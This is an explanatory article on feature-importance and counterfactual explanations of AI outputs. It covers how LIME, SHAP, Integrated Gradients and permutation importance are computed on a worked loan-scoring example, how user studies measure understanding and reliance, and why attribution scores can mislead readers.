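# Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations: what they show, how they mislead, and whether they help users and auditors understand AI

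## What the two kinds of explanation say, and how understanding is measured

Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations are two ways to account for an AI system's output. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a text, or a pixel in an image. A feature-importance explanation, also called a feature attribution, scores how much each feature counted towards the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the input, usually as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different output.

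People want explanations because many models are black boxes. The organisation that runs a model may keep its workings secret, or the model may have so many interacting parts that nobody can follow the calculation. Most explanations of these models are post hoc, which means a separate procedure produces them after training. LIME and SHAP, two well-known feature-importance methods, both work this way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a post hoc method represents a complex model with something simpler, so it rarely captures the model's reasoning in full, and two methods can disagree about the same output. The person who receives the explanation usually cannot check it.

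Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over many inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of a local question about why a particular loan application was rejected. They expect local explanations to suit someone who needs a justification for a single decision, and global ones someone looking for bias or scientific understanding.

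### A small loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, with money in thousands of euros, and approves any application that reaches 60:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job

One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in her job. Her score is 60 − 30 + 8 = 38, and the bank refuses her.

The formula is a simple and complete global description of the model, so anyone who has it can answer every question about the model's behaviour. The applicant does not have it. A feature-importance explanation of why she was refused might read: "Your debt pulled your score down. Your income pushed it up, and your time in the job added a little." A counterfactual explanation might read: "With an income of 41,000 euros, and the same debt and time in your job, you would have got the loan."

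Both sentences are true of the model, but the feature-importance one holds only if the bank compares her with a blank application, all zeros. If the bank compared her with its average customer, she might get a different list. (The next section covers this choice of comparison, called the baseline.) She can't tell from the sentence about debt and income how far she was from approval. The sentence about 41,000 euros gives her one way to be approved, but she can't tell from it that clearing her debt would also have worked. She could not reconstruct the formula from either sentence.

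### Who reads an explanation

The applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), decision subjects want explanations to seek recourse (steps that would turn the decision in their favour) or to contest the decision. For recourse, she has to know what to change and by how much. To contest the refusal, she has to know whether the bank got her debt wrong or counted something it should not have. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds that contesting a decision also depends on power, especially where the person deciding has no incentive to take the subject's side.

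Decision subjects may also want information that neither kind of explanation contains, such as the intentions behind a system. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher about one of two systems, an employment-prediction algorithm or a health wristband for older people, before deciding whether to adopt it. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated.

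A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation before making the decision instead needs a way to tell when to believe it. Needs also change with time and experience. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, but wants the reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

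That second person is an auditor, a person or body outside the development team who checks a model for faults. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) groups auditors with regulators and judges, who evaluate a system's performance or the legality of an output, usually after the fact. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that they may want rigorous documentation and evidence that the system complies with legal and ethical standards. An auditor of the bank learns little from a single refusal, and needs to know the pattern across thousands of applicants and whether the bank's own account of it is credible.

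*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that most local explanations were used by machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who wanted to check models before release. It also found that organisations seldom showed these explanations to end users or to the people affected.

### What counts as help

Studies of whether explanations help people often seem to contradict one another. Frequently they have measured different things.

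In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong. For example, a participant might study some explained loan decisions, then predict whether the bank's model would approve a new applicant. Showing participants an explanation of the test case itself can reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, can include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. Their participants studied 16 examples without explanations, predicted the model's outputs on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted again on the same new cases, so that any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. They also balanced cases where the model was right with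 cases where it was wrong, because otherwise participants could score well by answering the underlying question themselves and ignoring the model.

*Predicting the effect of a change* is a related test. The participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the input. For example, the participant might predict whether the loan applicant would get the loan if she halved her debt. Someone who has read that debt pulled her score down may well say yes, but her score would rise only to 53, which isn't enough for approval. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulation, though it can test any kind of explanation, not just counterfactual ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more demanding version, in which participants must themselves say what to change to get a desired output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*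 (2026) uses the version with ready-made edits to test explanations of language models.

Researchers can also ask people to *state the model's rule*, which turns out to be a separate ability from predicting its outputs. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The classification depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. Of the 51 participants whose heatmaps were fully accurate, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule; nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of putting an abstract shape into words. Still, an auditor who can predict a model's outputs must also be able to write down what is wrong with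 it.

When a person makes a decision with AI advice, the obvious measure is the *accuracy of the final decision*, judged against the truth rather than the model's output. But two people can be equally accurate even if only one of them catches any of the AI's errors. Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 loan cases. An officer who accepts all of it gets 80 cases right. A colleague who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but also 10 of the 80 right ones, gets 80 right as well.

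Measures of *reliance* separate the two officers. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Many recent experiments go further and record what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 of them used this two-step procedure. It yields four informative outcomes, set out here as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines them:

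| First decision | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep their answer among those who start out right and get wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share who switch to the AI's answer among those who start out wrong and get right advice. The table's definition of "over-reliance" excludes people who would have made the same mistake alone, but many other studies include them. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

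Finally, researchers can ask people how well they understand the system or how much they trust it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and people whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust. These ratings don't measure whether people could predict the system any better.

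### Why ratings cannot replace the tests

Questionnaires are easy to run, and the field has relied on them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, since they searched only titles and abstracts for signs of human testing. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Perhaps more worrying, many of the evaluations in the 128 papers amounted to asking participants whether they thought the explanation was explainable, yes or no.

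Answers to that sort of question do not track what people can do. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations had positive effects on people's sense of understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared felt and actual ability in one experiment, where 200 participants worked with a system that judged the sentiment of sentences. Heatmaps left people feeling better able to predict the system than bar charts carrying the same information, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Adding randomness to the system lowered their accuracy without changing how able they felt. The correlation between felt and actual ability was 0.05. People who trusted the system more were worse at predicting it. Once the analysis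 allowed for trust and other factors, however, people who felt able to predict the system did somewhat better.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is compatible with a modest link or none, and Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out a link. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, about four in ten participants who saw misplaced heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The groups these participants were in averaged 53 to 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

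People can even give higher ratings to the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI. Some explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised; others showed four similar plates. Most participants preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants got 48% of the answers right with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates.

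A likely reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes research that applies this idea to simplified local explanations. The loan applicant who reads about the 41,000 euros may feel that she understands the bank's model, when she has learned only how it handles her case. A further problem with trust, which Raees and Papangelis describe, is that people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will want to use a system.

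### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on all or part of their real task, such as by counting the errors doctors catch when diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task, and forward simulation is the standard example. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, and researchers instead compute a property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions or how accurately it reflects what drives the model (its faithfulness). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated.

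Results from simpler evaluations do not always carry over to real use. Buçinca and colleagues also ran their meal experiment as a prediction task, in which participants had to say what the AI would decide. Participants were 64% accurate with both kinds of explanation, and most trusted the AI that showed similar plates. When participants had to make the decision themselves, trust shifted to the AI that listed ingredients, and the two kinds of explanation differed in how often people caught the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results changed because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it.

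Even their decision task used online workers and a simulated AI, so it still didn't test experts doing their jobs. This is typical, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

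## How feature-importance scores are computed

A feature-importance method has to vary the input to score the features, and the main methods differ in how they vary it. The loan model is simple enough to work through by hand. It calculates points as 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job, and it gave 38 points to an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in her job.

### Gradients

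The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradients are the weights in the formula: 2 points per thousand euros of income, −3 per thousand of debt, and 4 per year in the job. They are the same for every applicant, but they depend on the units. If the bank recorded time in the job in months, that gradient would fall from 4 to about 0.33, changing it from the largest of the three in magnitude to the smallest.

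In a neural network, the gradients differ from input to input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used them to explain image classifiers. Its method takes an image and a class, such as "dog", and computes the gradient of the class's score with respect to every pixel. This requires one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training. Dropping the gradients' signs gives a heatmap, or saliency map, that is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most. In effect, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation that holds only near that image.

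That approximation misleads when the output has levelled off. Suppose the bank stopped counting years in the job after the fifth. For an applicant with 8 years, the gradient would be zero because a ninth year would add nothing, yet her time in the job has earned her 20 points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic fault in plain gradients and reports that in practice it makes them highlight irrelevant features.

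### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, measures the whole distance from a reference input, the baseline. For images they use an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at many points along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

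Here F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values for feature i. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at each point, and the integral averages these gradients. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value.

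With a baseline of 0 years, the gradient for the applicant with 8 years in her job is 4 over the first 5 years and 0 over the last 3, which averages 2.5. Multiplying that average by 8 gives 20, the points she earned.

The method also exposed a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

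### LIME

Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients, which an outsider may not have and which some models, such as decision trees, do not usefully provide. LIME needs only the ability to run the model on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels, and treat each part as either on or off.
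2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. For an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only as many parts as a reader can take in.

The weights of the fitted linear model are the explanation. The fit makes the following sum as small as possible:

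Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of which parts are on, f(z) is the real model's output, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of that output. The closeness weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave large weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

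Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off won't show why. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, though users can detect the poor fit from the size of the error.

The person running LIME also has to decide what "off" means. If it means zero, LIME scores the loan applicant's income at 60, her debt at −30 and her years in the job at 8. The first section's explanation that her income pushed her score up came from these numbers.

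### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's closeness weights are set by rough judgement. Their method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose three men win a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly, and they answer 5, 4 and 0. They join the team one at a time, and each man gets credit for the dollars his arrival adds. If the man who answers 5 arrives before the man who answers 4, he adds 5 dollars and the other adds nothing. If he arrives after him, he adds 1 dollar and the other adds 4. Averaged over all possible orders, the credits are 3, 2 and 0 dollars.

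In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The method therefore needs a value function, which gives the payoff when only some of the features have "arrived". Lundberg and Lee use an expected output: v(S) is the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown. The SHAP score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

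The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S.

The average loan applicant in this example has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 5 years in the job, and scores 76. With nothing known about the refused applicant, the expected output is therefore 76. Filling in her income of 30 lowers it to 56, her debt of 10 lowers it to 50, and her 2 years in the job lower it to 38. Her SHAP scores are −20 for income, −6 for debt and −12 for years in the job. The order in which the features are filled in doesn't affect these scores, because the formula adds its terms. For a linear model, each score is the feature's weight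 times the applicant's value minus the average value.

Strictly, SHAP compares the input with a set of reference cases and averages the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that for linear models, comparing the input with a single average case gives the same answer. The two answers generally differ for other models.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Three features make 8 sets, and twenty make more than a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about twenty features. Software can instead draw random orders and average the changes. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, keeps LIME's regression but replaces the closeness weights with ones that yield exact Shapley values if every set is included. For models built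 from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact scores quickly.

### Completeness and linearity

The applicant's three scores sum to −38, the gap between her 38 points and the average applicant's 76. This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of cases). Integrated Gradients has it too. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it as a check that a method accounts for the whole output, which matters when people use the number itself, as when an insurer sets a premium. Completeness also rules out the levelling-off problem, because if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs, that feature's score must equal the entire gap.

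Both methods also satisfy linearity. If a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score for the combined model is the average of its scores for the two. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted scores to preserve whatever linear structure a network has. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a related definition, which says that when a model has no interactions between features, each feature's score should be what it would be if that feature were considered alone. In such a model, the loan applicant's debt score does not depend on her income. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither property guarantees that a reader can tell from the scores how the output would respond to a change, as the next section discusses.

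Lundberg and Lee built their case for SHAP on properties like these. A simple model, they argue, is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler one to stand in for it. They showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all use the same kind of stand-in, a base value plus an amount for each feature present. They then set three requirements:

- *Local accuracy*: the base value and the amounts add up to the model's output.
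- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets nothing.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three. Any other method of the same form either gives scores with the wrong total or sometimes lowers a feature's score when the model has come to depend on it more. This is a strong argument for Shapley values, since either failure would be hard to defend to someone relying on the scores.

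Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide credit for a sickness score between two symptoms, and 52 people to divide credit for the quiz winnings. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. The tests were small and used problems that people can solve in their heads, so they are better evidence for Shapley's way of dividing credit than for SHAP as an explanation of complex models.

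More than one method satisfies both completeness and linearity. Suppose a bank scores a couple by the lower of their two incomes, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is no income. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the lower earner, because the lower income sets the score at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's rule gives each partner half, because the score stays at zero unless both incomes are included. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. Integrated Gradients breaks Lundberg and Lee's consistency requirement, because its scores also depend on outputs partway between the baseline and the input. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients was the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution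 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each of which singles it out within a class of methods.

A larger gap in the case for SHAP is that the proof doesn't establish which value function to use, only how to divide a payoff once someone has chosen the function. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that one model and one input can therefore have several sets of Shapley values.

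### Choosing the comparison

The bank could reasonably compare the refused applicant with a typical approved applicant instead of an average one. Suppose the typical approved applicant has an income of 42, a debt of 3 and 6 years in the job, which gives a score of 99. The table shows the refused applicant's SHAP scores, measured in turn against this person, the average applicant and a blank application.

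| Compared with | Score of the comparison | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank application (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +60 | −30 | +8 | +38 |
| Average applicant (40, 8, 5) | 76 | −20 | −6 | −12 | −38 |
| Typical approved applicant (42, 3, 6) | 99 | −24 | −21 | −16 | −61 |

Debt matters least when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but it comes second, close behind income, when she is compared with the approved one. Income's score changes sign when she is compared with a blank application. The model and the applicant are the same in every row. All three rows are correct, but they explain different things: why she scored above zero, why she scored below average, and why she scored below people who get loans. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore treat Shapley scores as contrasts between an input and a chosen set of reference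 inputs.

Some kinds of data have a fairly natural baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image. A loan application has no obvious equivalent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zero baseline can give strange scores because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. With an average baseline, any feature at its average value scores zero. An applicant with the average debt of 8 would learn that her debt counted for nothing, although it took 24 points off her score. Sarpong and Commey conclude that anyone who publishes such scores should state the assumptions behind them, including the baseline.

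### Features that go together

SHAP also requires a decision about how to handle the unknown features. When only the applicant's 2 years in the job are known, the method can average the model's output over the incomes of all applicants, which treats the features as independent. Alternatively, it can use only the incomes of applicants with 2 years in the job, which accounts for the correlation between income and time in the job.

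The choice changes the scores. Suppose applicants with 2 years in the job earn 34 on average, those who earn 30 have 3 years on average, and debt is unrelated to either. Accounting for the correlation between income and years changes the applicant's income score from −20 to −18 and her years score from −12 to −14, because each feature now gives some information about the other.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP to account for correlations between features, then offered a simplification that assumes the features are independent, which makes SHAP easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland argued in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that this simplification can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and developed a way to avoid it. Assuming independence can involve running the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the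 job.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue the opposite, that treating features as independent is the right definition and not a simplification. They imagine a model that uses only the first of two yes/no features, which always agree in the data. The model's average output is ½, and its output is 1 when both features are "yes". For that case, treating the features as independent gives the first feature ½ and the second 0. Respecting the correlation gives each of them ¼, so a feature the model never uses gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues argue that to explain the model, one should ask what happens when someone sets an input to a given value, which leaves the other inputs unchanged.

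Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster when they used the independent scores. In a linear model, a feature's independent score equals the drop in the prediction when that feature is set to its average, so this result was close to guaranteed.

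The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the scores that accounted for correlations between genes identified more of the 40. The model had tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group, and these scores spread the credit to the others.

The independent version suits the refused applicant better, because the applicant is asking about the bank's model. The other version may interest an auditor who suspects that a model is using a stand-in for a feature the bank removed, such as sex, though Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins. This second version is also harder to compute, because someone has to estimate how the features depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a recent attempt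 at this. Both versions are called SHAP. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP treats features as independent by default, while TreeSHAP users can choose whether to do so.

### Permutation importance

Each method so far explains a single output. Permutation importance is a global method, which measures how much a model's accuracy over many cases depends on a feature. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a version for any model.

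To test years in the job, an analyst would take past borrowers whose repayment record is known and measure the model's average error in predicting it. The analyst would then shuffle the years column, so that each borrower gets somebody else's number, and measure the error again. The importance of the feature is the ratio

MR = error after shuffling / original error

Model reliance (MR) is the model's error after a feature is shuffled, divided by its error before. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. Some analysts use the difference between the two errors instead. Breiman shuffled once at random, while Fisher and colleagues average over all possible swaps between cases.

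Unlike a SHAP score, the ratio depends on the model's accuracy, so the analyst must know the true outcomes to compute it. The two measures can disagree sharply. If time in the job were unrelated to repayment, income or debt, shuffling it would leave the expected error unchanged and the ratio would be 1, even though the refused applicant lost 12 points because of it compared with the average. To see which features move the outputs most overall, an analyst can average the sizes of the SHAP scores over many cases, as Chen and colleagues did to rank the genes.

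A different procedure trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. Fisher and colleagues object that this does not measure how much either model relies on the feature, because the new model may have learned to get the same information from other features.

Permutation importance describes only the model being tested, and another model might predict just as well from different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also compute the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict about equally well. If the lowest reliance is large, no model of that type can predict that well without relying heavily on the feature.

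## What a feature-importance score does not tell the reader

Compared with the average applicant, the refused loan applicant has SHAP scores of −20 for income, −6 for debt and −12 for years in the job. These scores are correct but easy to misread. The −20 means only that her income is below average, not that more income would lower her score. Every extra thousand euros would raise it by 2 points. Debt can still be worth working on despite its small score. She is 22 points short of approval, and paying off 7,400 euros of debt would be enough. Otherwise, she would need 11,000 euros more income or five and a half more years in the job.

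*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found a similar gap in SHAP explanations of a credit model. Monthly income was highlighted in 48.1% of the explanations, but changing income alone could have produced the desired decision in only 20.6% of those cases. For the share of available credit in use, the figures were 32.3% and 10.7%.

With a linear model, a reader who knows the averages can work out a feature's weight from its score. The applicant's income is 10 below average and its score is −20, so the weight is −20 divided by −10, or 2. With other models this is not always possible, and even a score of zero can mislead.

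### A zero score for the feature that matters

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features, each of which is 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1. Changing x₂ alone has no effect, and the output can change only if x₁ changes. Yet SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25.

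If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Adding x₂ first raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and adding x₁ second then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so the average contribution of x₁ is zero. The other feature, x₂, contributes 0.5 when added first and nothing when added second, an average of 0.25.

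A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores are working as intended. They add up to 0.25, exactly the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75, and SHAP was never meant to show whether a feature could change the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an earlier paper from the same line of criticism, responds that if a crucial feature can score zero, the scores will mislead people who use them to make decisions, whatever the scores mean technically. It adds that earlier advocates had justified Shapley values with stronger claims, for example that feature values with the same influence on a prediction get scores of the same size.

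Both sides agree on the arithmetic. The defence justifies treating the score as a way of dividing the gap, but not the common reading of zero as "this feature made no difference". *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that what a zero Shapley value means depends entirely on the value function. Researchers do rely on the common reading. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria that "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' survival.

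The two-feature model is artificial, but the problem can occur without yes/no features or sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model in which the decisive feature scores 0 and the other scores 0.5. These examples prove that misleading zeros are possible, but not that they are common in models trained on real data.

Their correction, first proposed in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), keeps Shapley's rule but changes the value function. A set of features is worth 1 if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, fixing x₁ guarantees the output and fixing x₂ does not, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

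The correction has a drawback, as the loan model shows. A large enough change in any one of the applicant's three features would get her approved, so only keeping all three at their current values guarantees a refusal. Each feature therefore gets a corrected score of one third. From these scores, she would learn that any of the three could change the decision, but not the direction or size of the change she needs.

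The corrected scores are also hard to compute. For complex models, the group's software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. The average match, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The two methods measure different things, so a mismatch doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

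They also quote a more practical defence from a recent paper, which acknowledges SHAP's limitations but notes that it is widely used and has played a part in published discoveries. They respond that popularity cannot establish rigour.

### Two models with the same score

Nonzero scores can also mislead. Suppose a bank compares an applicant who earns 30 with two customers who earn 10 and 50, and scores all three with a model whose only input is income. The table shows the outputs of two models the bank might use.

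| Income | 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

Both models give the applicant 60 points and the two customers an average of 50. Income is the only feature, so by completeness its score is +10 under both models. But if the applicant's income rose to 35, their points would rise to 70 under model A and fall to 50 under model B, and nobody could tell from the +10 which would happen.

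Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat the reader as someone running a test. The reader asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and applies some rule to the scores to choose one. The rule's specificity is its chance of answering "rises" when that is correct, and its sensitivity is its chance of answering "falls" when that is correct. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models under consideration for which the answer is correct. The theorem states that for any rule

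specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Always answering "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit without using the scores, which is the sense in which the scores are "no better than random guessing".

The proof generalises the example of models A and B. For any two ways a model might behave near the case, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models, one that behaves each way, with identical scores. Any rule based on the scores must therefore answer "falls" with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

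The construction is possible because a complete method compares the model's output with its average over the baseline inputs, some of which are far from the case. Changing the model's outputs for those distant inputs can give the score any value without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the models under consideration include some that behave in the specified way near the case and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

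Model B is a worst case, and the bank's real model may look nothing like it. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied what happens on average in a simple family of one-variable models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. For instance, when a = 1 and n = 2, the output at x = 1 is 0, and the average output for the two reference inputs −0.8 and 0.8 is 0.64. The score is therefore −0.64, even though increasing x from 1 would increase the output.

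### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinarily trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and generated explanations for 20 test cases per network. To check how each network behaved, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

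The recourse task was to tell whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output on average. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, simpler local methods did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for local slopes to be informative. On images, every method was close to guessing.

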